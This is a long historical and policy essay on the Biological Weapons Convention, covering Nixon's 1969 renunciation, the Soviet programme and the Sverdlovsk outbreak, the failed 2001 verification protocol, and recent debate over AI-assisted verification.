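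This account leaves out the American military's secret field trials. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book by Ed Regis, points out that the trials had shown how many people such weapons could kill. On this view, Nixon's renunciation sent other countries a deliberately misleading message that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to a general who needs to know when and where it will work.

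Nuclear weapons also made the decision easier, because a country with thousands of warheads did not need biological weapons to deter anyone. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking whether the United States should keep a few as a deterrent. Nixon answered that if somebody used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em".

Smaller countries had no such alternative, which was another reason to discourage everyone from developing biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. The colonel showing him around said that one building held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores, which would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson soon concluded that this was a poor argument for the programme.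 The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap substitute would help its enemies more than it helped the United States.

The war in Vietnam probably explains the timing. American forces were spraying herbicides such as Agent Orange and using large amounts of tear gas, and critics at home and abroad called this chemical warfare. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. In the summer of 1969, outside scientists warned Kissinger that the routine use of tear gas was weakening the psychological barriers to using lethal gas. By October Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, was complaining to Kissinger that his delegation would have trouble there if the government did not settle its position.

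Giving up germ weapons answered some of this criticism without affecting the war. Nixon's order exempted herbicides and tear gas from its renunciation of chemical weapons, and his officials prepared a statement that the Geneva Protocol did not cover them either. But in December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that interpreted the Protocol as banning both.

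The military and strategic arguments explain why Nixon renounced biological weapons in particular better than Vietnam does. The Vietnam protests were mostly about chemicals, and he kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. His advisers thought the country could do without biological weapons, so his example is limited evidence about renouncing a weapon that a government still wants.

### The Soviet reversal

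Other governments welcomed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had none and did not intend to make any. But according to the U.S. Department of State, governments generally recognised that such declarations could not replace a binding commitment. A later president could easily have reversed Nixon's decision.

The deadlock in Geneva continued after the declarations. The committee, by then enlarged to 26 members and renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, spent 1970 debating whether to cover chemical and biological weapons in one treaty. The Soviet Union and some other countries still wanted a single treaty.

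On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies changed their position and introduced a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The American negotiating history does not explain the change. The Soviet Communist Party opened its congress in Moscow that day, and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to present a "peace programme" that included bans on weapons of mass destruction. A biological treaty was one of the few items on which he could expect quick results. It would also bind the United States to what had been only a president's decision. The Soviet government risked little by signing, because the proposed treaty did not provide for inspectors.

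The last point now looks worse than it did in 1971, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing. This does not prove that Brezhnev's government planned the deception when it changed its position, since a state may sign a treaty for diplomatic reasons and let its generals decide later whether to comply.

The American and Soviet representatives then worked out a common text, as they had for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and a treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed. On 5 August 1971 they submitted separate but identical drafts. The other delegations could still propose changes, but the two governments whose agreement mattered most had already settled the main terms.

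The General Assembly commended the finished treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. In the memorandum, Rogers advised Nixon to start planning a signing ceremony. France abstained because it thought the treaty lacked adequate international controls and might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical weapons. The following June, France instead banned biological weapons under its own law. China had taken no part in the negotiations, and its representative called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. Both countries joined in 1984.

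### What the Convention bans

Article I, the main prohibition, bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Prophylactic purposes include vaccines, and protective ones include masks and detectors. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion, because whether an agent is legal depends on its purpose, not on whether it appears on a list.

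Under this test, a laboratory at Fort Detrick may keep a small quantity of anthrax to test a vaccine. Growing it in a 10,000-gallon reactor would be very hard to justify, because no vaccine project needs so many spores. The type of agent can also count against its owner, for example if somebody has made a bacterium resistant to every known antibiotic and can give no medical reason.

Article I does not list specific agents, so it does not need amending whenever somebody discovers or invents a new one. It applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and therefore covers agents synthesized from scratch, although nobody could synthesize a virus in 1972.

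However, compliance with a list is easier to check. An inspector can test a sample against a list, but applying the general-purpose criterion requires judging why a laboratory holds the sample. The Convention sets no permitted quantities and does not define a peaceful purpose, so in practice each government is the first to judge whether its own programme is legal.

The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A government can hardly claim a peaceful purpose for a bomb full of anthrax, though it can for a flask of it.

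Article II requires parties to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful uses within nine months of entry into force. Article III forbids them to transfer the banned items to anyone or to help any state, group of states or international organisation acquire them. Article IV requires each state to prevent the banned activities by anyone on its territory. The Convention applies to companies and universities only through the laws that each government passes and enforces under this article.

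Articles V to VII set out how parties should respond to suspected violations. Parties must first consult each other, directly or through UN procedures. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Article VII requires them to help a party in danger, but only if the Council decides that a violation caused the danger. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each veto Council decisions, so any of them could block an investigation of itself or an ally.

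Article X offers states a benefit for joining, one that matters most to poorer countries. Parties must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and states with advanced biology must help others develop it. This can conflict with Article III, which bans helping anyone acquire biological weapons, because a fermenter exported for vaccine production could also be used in a weapons programme. The Convention contains no procedure for deciding such cases.

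### What happened to the British plan for investigations

The British draft would have provided a better way of investigating complaints. A state that believed somebody had attacked it with biological weapons could have complained to the UN Secretary-General, who would have investigated and reported to the Security Council. Britain also drafted a Council resolution asking the Secretary-General to prepare for such cases, so that experts could arrive while there was still evidence to collect. No state could have vetoed an investigation before it began, though any permanent member of the Council could still have blocked action on the report.

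| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use in war | Banned in all circumstances | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Toxins | Absent until a revision in 1970 | Covered |
| Research aimed at production | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Complaint about use | Secretary-General investigates | No separate procedure |
| Complaint about production or possession | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |

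The United States and the Soviet Union dropped the plan when they wrote the joint text. Soviet governments had long insisted that questions of international security belong to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and they were wary of giving the Secretary-General independent powers. The drafters also left the ban on use out of Article I and relied on the Geneva Protocol instead, as the Soviet side preferred. Without that ban, a special procedure for complaints about use no longer had an obvious place in the treaty.

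The United States did not push hard for the British version. It had already given up its weapons, so even a weakly enforced treaty gained it a Soviet promise in exchange for almost nothing. American officials also had little reason to want a ban on research, since Nixon's order allowed their scientists to study offensive methods for defensive purposes.

Even the full British plan would not have verified the ban on possession. It had no provision for routine inspections, and a complaint about a secret factory would have gone to the Security Council, as under the final treaty. The negotiators dropped a way to investigate an attack after it had happened, which would have given some protection against open use but very little against a hidden programme like the Soviet one.

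The Convention's text did not ban use, so the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol also stayed in place. A state could join the Convention and still formally claim a right under the Protocol to retaliate with weapons it was no longer allowed to own. Several governments later withdrew their reservations for this reason. In 1996 the parties agreed that any use of biological weapons would violate the Convention, because using a weapon requires having it.

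### Signature and the long wait in the Senate

Moscow was eager for a prominent ceremony. In the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pressed Kissinger to confirm that Nixon would attend. He wanted a date between 20 and 24 March 1972, while the British had suggested 28 March. Kissinger promised him a positive answer and seemed not to mind the date as long as the signing took place.

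The Convention opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April. Nixon sent it to the Senate on 10 August and called it the first agreement since the Second World War to eliminate a whole class of weapons.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then set the Convention aside. Nixon had also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, while maintaining that it allowed herbicides and tear gas in war. The committee rejected this interpretation and would not consider the Convention until it had settled the dispute over the Protocol. Nixon's 1969 decision had exempted herbicides and tear gas, which US forces were using in Vietnam, and this exemption delayed the biological treaty that grew out of the same decision.

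President Ford broke the deadlock in late 1974 by offering to renounce the first use of herbicides in war and most military uses of tear gas. American troops had left Vietnam by then, so the concession was much easier for him to make than it would have been for Nixon. Fred Iklé, the head of the government's arms control agency, testified on 10 December, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously six days later.

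The Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. All three completed theirs on 26 March 1975, and the treaty took effect that day. The senators had delayed ratification over another treaty and a different kind of weapon, so the 35 months between signature and entry into force are a poor guide to how long a treaty takes when it isn't tied to a separate dispute.

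### The height of the Cold War, or détente?

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war in 1962, but by 1969 they were trying to reduce tension, a policy known as détente. They opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on nuclear weapons on 17 November 1969, eight days before Nixon renounced biological weapons. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect in March 1970, and the four powers that occupied Berlin signed an agreement on the city in September 1971. Six weeks after the Convention's signing ceremony, Nixon flew to Moscow, where he and Brezhnev signed the first limits on their nuclear missiles. People who cite the Convention as proof that bitter enemies can agree often place it at the height of the Cold War, but these dates suggest that the two countries were less hostile by then.

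The State Department's historians describe the multilateral arms talks of these years as basically conversations between Washington and Moscow and "part of the cold war superpower struggle". The two governments still supported opposite sides in wars during détente, but détente gave them reasons to keep some business separate from those wars.

The weeks around the signing show how difficult this was. North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed, began a large offensive against the South on 30 March 1972. According to *U.S.-Soviet Relations and the Spring Offensive in Vietnam, March 30–April 18, 1972*, Nixon told Kissinger that morning to warn Dobrynin that the attack might spoil relations with Brezhnev. Over lunch the same day, Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed the floor plan of the Kremlin, where Nixon was to stay during the summit. Kissinger's staff complained in a memorandum that the Soviets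 had announced the signing ceremony a day early.

Nixon used the ceremony to pressure his guests. With Dobrynin present, he said great powers had a duty not to encourage other countries to use force, a clear reference to Soviet support for Hanoi. Afterwards he met Kissinger in the Oval Office for 22 minutes. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), an archivists' log of the recording, lists the ceremony as one of the subjects they discussed, along with a B-52 strike, the mining of ports and the possible cancellation of the Moscow summit.

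Some writers quote Nixon as privately calling the Convention a "jackass treaty", and trace the phrase to the White House tapes of April 1972. The log of the signing-day recording lists topics but has no transcript, so it cannot confirm that he used the phrase in that conversation. The remark would not be out of character. The Office of the Historian mentions "occasional grumbling" about arms control on the tapes, although its historians also think that Nixon and Kissinger did more for arms control than people usually recognise. If the quotation is accurate, it suggests that Nixon thought the treaty unimportant, which would fit his earlier decision to give up the weapons without asking for anything in return.

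The talks on chemical weapons show that détente alone was not enough to produce a ban. The same governments discussed chemical weapons in the same forum during the same years, and in Article IX of the Convention they promised to keep negotiating a ban on them. That ban did not open for signature until January 1993, almost 21 years after the Convention did. It took longer because both sides still wanted their chemical weapons and would not give them up without inspections. By contrast, the United States had already abandoned its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union could sign the Convention without accepting inspections.

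## How well was the Convention obeyed, and why was verification never added?

The Soviet Union was already breaking the Convention when it took effect in March 1975. Article II allowed members nine months to give up their biological weapons, but the Soviet Union spent the next 17 years developing more of them, in the largest biological weapons programme on record.

Other parties have a better record, as far as anyone can tell without inspectors. South Africa, which ratified the Convention in 1975, ran a much smaller programme in the 1980s. The US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes today, and both governments deny it.

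### Weapons work behind a civilian front

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded party leaders that molecular biology could produce better ones. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medicines. It made some medicines, but its main institutes developed bacteria and viruses for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own laboratories.

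One Biopreparat institute, at Obolensk near Moscow, worked on bacteria such as plague. Another, Vector in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to grow anthrax if war came. Ken Alibek, who ran that plant and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, claimed that it could make 300 tonnes in ten months. He also said the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures, but the United States later paid to dismantle the plant, including ten fermenters that each held 20,000 litres.

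Leitenberg and Zilinskas give the fullest account in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), which draws on interviews with former Soviet scientists and the papers of a Communist Party official. They describe a huge effort with rather modest results. Scientists made some bacteria resistant to antibiotics, but most of the agents the army could have used were ones it had known for decades. They also found little evidence of how the generals meant to use these agents.

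### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

Doctors can often tell whether a patient ate or inhaled anthrax bacteria, because eating them usually causes illness in the gut, while inhaling them causes illness in the chest. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and two colleagues published their findings on 42 of the dead, all of whom had the damage to lymph nodes in the chest that inhaled anthrax causes.

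Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had visited Fort Detrick, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk to test that explanation. He and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

The team started from an official list of 68 people who had died, and checked it against gravestones, hospital notes and interviews with families and survivors. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and asked where each had lived and worked in early April. Most of the daytime locations fell inside a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

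Weather records from a nearby airport point to Monday 2 April as the date of exposure, because the wind blew along this line that day, shortly before the first people fell ill. Some victims were army reservists who had come to the area for classes that began that day. Contaminated meat could hardly have caused cases along a single line, since people would have carried it home in every direction.

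The study established that anthrax had escaped from a military site and that the Soviet government had lied about it, but not what the laboratory was making. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount that a laboratory testing a vaccine might also lose. The Convention permits vaccine tests, so the outbreak alone did not prove a breach.

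### Evidence from insiders

The proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He explained Biopreparat's purpose and described work to make plague resistant to antibiotics. The American and British governments protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, who let their experts visit four institutes in January 1991.

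The Soviet hosts had cleaned the sites beforehand and refused to answer some questions, but the visitors still left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. The institutes had aerosol test chambers and equipment on a scale that vaccine work could not explain, and a researcher at Vector let slip that his institute was working with smallpox.

Alibek emigrated to the United States in 1992 and wrote a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999). His account agrees on the main points with Pasechnik's, which British officials had heard in 1989. Other specialists doubt some of his claims, such as his report of work to combine smallpox with Ebola. Colleagues told him that the Sverdlovsk accident happened because a worker removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. But he dated the accident to Friday, 30 March, when the wind would have carried the spores elsewhere.

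President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In April he banned offensive work by decree, and in May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB had acknowledged the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, so he had some reason to blame the army. But Russia's official declaration to the other parties that year acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992. In September Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. The visits ended within a few years, before any foreign inspector had entered the main military laboratories, and Russian officials have since retreated from the admission.

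### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Many participants in the Soviet programme said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek recalled that he believed this until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. His superiors nevertheless wanted a report saying that the American programme continued. There is good evidence that Soviet scientists held this belief, but much less evidence that it caused the decision to expand the Soviet programme. The leaders who made that decision left no public record of their reasons, and the episode suggests that the belief was also convenient for people whose jobs depended on it.

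The Americans gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. Nixon had allowed defensive research, and outsiders couldn't see where it stopped. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, though Biopreparat already existed by then.

Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the American government had encouraged the suspicion on purpose. He wrote that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet military intelligence false reports of a secret American biological programme. In a similar, well-documented operation, an American sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, spent years passing the Soviets a mixture of real and false papers about nerve gas. Garthoff's account of the biological operation depends heavily on what former officials told him. Leitenberg and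 Zilinskas devote a chapter to the subject, but no published Soviet document shows that the false reports reached the leaders or changed their minds. The deception may well have strengthened a belief that Soviet officers already held.

The evidence better supports a domestic explanation. The Soviet government had suppressed genetics for decades under Stalin and Khrushchev, and by 1970 Soviet biologists were far behind those in the West. Ovchinnikov could win money for the field by promising the army new weapons. Several scientists in the programme describe his role this way, including Igor Domaradskij, who helped run it and wrote a memoir about it.

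The lack of inspections made it easier for the Soviet Union to keep a biological weapons programme. It also helps to explain why Soviet leaders thought they could do so after signing the Convention, though not why they wanted the weapons. They hid the programme for more than 15 years, and it took a defector to expose it.

### Complaints and declarations

The Convention's complaint procedures did not help much. The United States asked the Soviet Union about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in March 1980, and the Soviet Union falsely blamed contaminated meat. The United States never complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has ever made a complaint to the Council under the Convention. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted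 in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and past weapons programmes. No treaty article requires these declarations, and the parties still dispute whether they are wholly voluntary. Nobody checks them, and the Soviet Union, which took part from the beginning, did not mention its biological weapons.

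For the first two decades, far fewer than half of the parties sent a declaration in a typical year. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 190 parties, about three-fifths, had sent one for that year. This was the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025), Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the Convention's meetings. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that small states fail to report mainly because they lack staff and money. Most governments that do report keep their declarations from the public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 74 of the 113 declarations in a slightly earlier count were restricted.

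### The protocol of 2001

The parties also asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, nicknamed VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, work from a distance, while interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring need people or instruments on site. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful. For example, a government's declaration of the size of its fermenters is more credible if inspectors can visit, and it gives them something to compare with what they find.

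Negotiations on a binding protocol to the Convention began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites, some of them at random, and could have investigated suspected breaches at short notice, including at undeclared sites. Hosts could have covered equipment or closed off rooms to protect secrets.

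On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the protocol and said that further changes to it would not help. The American magazine Responsible Statecraft notes that this upended seven years of talks. The US government argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a weapons site off the list or make the weapons in a legitimate plant and clean up before anyone arrived. It also objected to the risk for honest states, since a visitor might see a drug company's production methods or learn where American defences against germ weapons were weak. It feared, too, that other governments would use the protocol to attack export controls on equipment such as fermenters.

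Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to catch every cheat. Inspections would force a cheat to hide more, involve more people in the lie and risk a mistake. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat support this, since the visitors learned a good deal even from sites that their hosts had prepared. The UN inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War support it too. Inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme. It denied having put them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. But in both cases the inspectors had advantages that inspectors under the protocol could not have counted on. Pasechnik had told the visitors to Biopreparat what to look for, and the inspectors in Iraq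 had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

On trade secrets, supporters pointed out that chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. European countries with large drug industries were also willing to accept the biological protocol. Critics complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the text and then rejected it for being weak. European governments that took part in the same export controls as the United States did not think the text would undo them.

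The argument about biodefence sharpened six weeks later, in September 2001, when the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The agencies had also secretly assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see how easily others could do it. Officials called this defensive research. Critics asked how the United States would have reacted if Russia had done the same.

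The United States argued convincingly that the protocol could not give high confidence in compliance, but its claim that the protocol would add nothing was much weaker. Other governments were obstacles too. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities that many delegations thought would create loopholes, and Iran and several other states were hostile to export controls. The American rejection stopped the protocol, which might have failed anyway. On the last day of the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating mandate, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year.

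### The working group since 2022

The parties did not formally return to verification until December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a working group on how to strengthen the Convention. The group decides by consensus and covers seven topics, including compliance and verification. The conference also wanted it to design two permanent bodies, one to review advances in science and one to organise aid for poorer members.

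The group has not tried to write a verification system. Under its draft report, another group would discuss one for 20 working days a year. The Convention's small support unit estimated that the new group would cost about $600,000 a year. CBW Events puts that at roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget, which implies a budget of about $2 million. The organisation that inspects chemical plants and weapons sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention spends more than 70 million euros a year.

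In August 2025, delegates broadly agreed that verification should begin with national declarations that an international body would evaluate. They disagreed about whether to start from the 2001 text or draft a new one, and whether to verify only the bans on weapons or also the promise of scientific cooperation in Article X.

Iran and Russia have blocked consensus most often in recent years. At the December 2025 session, Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was stalling. After four days, delegates had reached page 18 of a 29-page draft. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025 and planned three more sessions for 2026. The annual meeting of the parties that followed was scheduled for three days but lasted one because Russia blocked its agenda.

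### The American proposal for AI verification

President Trump surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The American government had avoided the subject of verification for more than two decades. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the statement a meaningful opportunity, and NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed it.

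Few details of Trump's proposal followed his speech. He had spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog, The Trench. The post also repeats a rumour in Geneva that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had the passage added late in the drafting. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, American diplomats invited other countries to join the initiative.

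Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. He suggested AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might also "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and when he returned to verification at the end, he did not mention AI. An activist asked how anyone would prepare such a system for verification and test whether it worked, and The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped the questions. The United States submitted no working paper to that month's session. When the working group met again in August 2026, it had only one working paper at the start, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological sites.

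### What AI could and could not do

AI could make better use of existing information. The declarations arrive in several languages and formats, and a language model could translate them, compare them with earlier years and point out gaps. It could also search public sources such as patents, budgets, equipment purchases and scientific papers. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the example of a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing in a particular field. People have noticed such changes without AI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the Americans were building a bomb.

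An analyst would then review each warning, and a government could use it to ask questions under Article V. If inspectors gained access to sites, AI could help them choose where to go. It might also help investigators judge whether an outbreak was natural. In Sverdlovsk, Meselson's team had to collect the victims' locations and weather records before comparing them. Software could now do the comparison in minutes, but investigators would still have to persuade a government to let interviewers in.

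*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) says that nobody has yet used AI tools to support reporting under the Convention. It describes proposals to use AI in verification as largely untested and, in some cases, politically contentious.

A monitoring system with access only to public declarations would cover about a third of those that states submit and would examine the most open countries most closely. Governments could provide the restricted declarations, but they would want to know who ran the system. A shared system might leak information from secret files, as CBW Events points out, and its users might not be able to see how it reached a conclusion. A government that wanted to cheat could plant false information in the public record, and Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, warns that somebody could adapt the monitoring algorithms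 to evade the treaty.

False alarms would be common even if the system were very accurate. Suppose five out of 10,000 laboratories were making weapons. A system that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would produce about 105 warnings, 100 of them false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever violators are rare. Someone would have to check each warning, and the Convention has no inspectors.

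AI also can't settle whether a laboratory has a peaceful reason for what it holds, which is the test under the general-purpose criterion. Biopreparat made real medicines, so much of its public record would have looked normal. Software might have flagged Obolensk or Stepnogorsk as unusually large, but the experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 got their information by walking through the buildings and talking to the staff.

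### Before the next review conference

The working group came closer to agreement in 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, fully or provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The rest includes some of the hardest disputes. Delegates had yet to settle whether the new bodies must work by consensus and what to say about sanctions and refused exports. On verification, they agreed on most of the topics that the new group would discuss, but the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". China wants a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and restated this position in a policy paper in November 2025. If delegates fail to agree on the whole report, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted.

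The group's last planned session is on 7–11 December 2026. The parties then hold their annual meeting on 14–16 December, where they are due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, wants that conference to put some of the decisions into effect at once, since the next one is not due until 2032. Even if that happens, the new group would spend the years between the two conferences discussing verification. In 2025 Guthrie expected substantive negotiations to come, at best, in the phase after that.

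Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode if the December session failed. Some delegates have begun to discuss using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That would avoid the quarrel over scientific cooperation, because the Protocol has nothing like Article X. However, the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so its parties could investigate a suspected attack but would have no basis for inspecting a hidden programme like Biopreparat.

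## Did the treaty or the older norm hold back biological weapons?

Few states besides the Soviet Union seem to have built biological weapons, and hardly any have used them since 1945. People who favour informal norms credit a moral taboo much older than the Convention, while people who favour treaties credit the legal ban. Both may be giving too much credit, since governments may have avoided these weapons because they had little use for them or feared retaliation.

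### Programmes and attacks

Nobody has a reliable list of biological weapons programmes. Carus (2017), in *A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)*, reviewed the public evidence and found that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a programme during that period. Most of these programmes were small and crude, and many were short-lived. None was active in 1920, but as many as eight may have been active in 1990, fifteen years after the Convention took effect.

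More states have been suspected of having biological weapons programmes than probably had them. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays for NTI (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues), counts 44 suspected states since 1915, of which 18 probably never had a programme and three only considered one. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) gives the example of Libya, where British and American experts found after 2003 that the long-suspected biological programme did not exist. That leaves 23 of the 44 states, but the true number could be higher or lower, because outsiders have also missed real programmes, as with the Soviet one.

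Japan carried out by far the worst attacks. According to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017), almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians. The Japanese army's Unit 731, based in occupied Manchuria, tested cholera, anthrax and other diseases on prisoners. In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas over the city of Ningbo.

Iraq probably came closest to a large attack after 1945. By January 1991 it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax bacteria and toxins, but it used none of them in the Gulf War. South Africa's programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 and supplied covert units with germs and poisons for assassinations. A former operative said his unit had also tried to contaminate the water of a refugee camp in Namibia with cholera.

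The table lists conflicts in which one side had biological weapons, or at least germs for sabotage.

| Side with the weapons | What it did | Legal position at the time | Could the enemy answer in kind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, First World War | Infected horses and mules bound for the Allies | Hague rules of 1907 banned poison | Probably not |
| Japan in China, to 1945 | Spread plague, cholera and other diseases | Geneva Protocol signed, not ratified | No |
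| Israel, war of 1948 | Put typhoid bacteria in wells | Outside the Geneva Protocol | No |
| United States, Korea and Vietnam | No confirmed use | Geneva Protocol signed, not ratified | No, though the Soviet Union might have |
| Rhodesia, 1970s | Reportedly put cholera in water supplies | Unrecognised state, outside the Convention | No |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1980s | No confirmed use | Party to both treaties | No |
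| South Africa, 1980s | Small covert poisonings | Party to both treaties | No |
| Iraq, Gulf War of 1991 | Filled bombs and warheads, used none | Party to the Protocol; Convention signed, not ratified | The United States had nuclear weapons |

The Israeli case became well documented only in 2022, when the historians Benny Morris and Benjamin Kedar published archival evidence. Other attacks may still be unknown, because an attacker can pass off an outbreak as natural. But Carus (2015) points out in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some reported attacks never took place.

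### A taboo against poison

People despised poison as a weapon long before anyone knew about bacteria. In *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, Cole looks at its use by tribal groups and ancient societies and suggests that this aversion may come from an old association between poison, medicine and mysticism.

*The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023) argues that germs provoke a particular disgust because they are invisible and get inside the body, where a victim cannot run away from them as they could from a gunman. Bentley also cites James Leonard, the chief American negotiator of the Convention, who said the aim was to get the norm "on the books". He could have meant that the norm already existed and needed writing down, or equally that it was too weak without a treaty.

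If the taboo was the main restraint, we would expect governments to have held back even when biological weapons would have helped them and nobody could punish them. We would also expect those that broke the taboo to have been ashamed to admit it. Attackers did hide what they had done, and Japan blew up much of Unit 731's headquarters in 1945. But this secrecy is weak evidence of shame, because armies keep most new weapons secret and anyone using poison has practical reasons to stay hidden.

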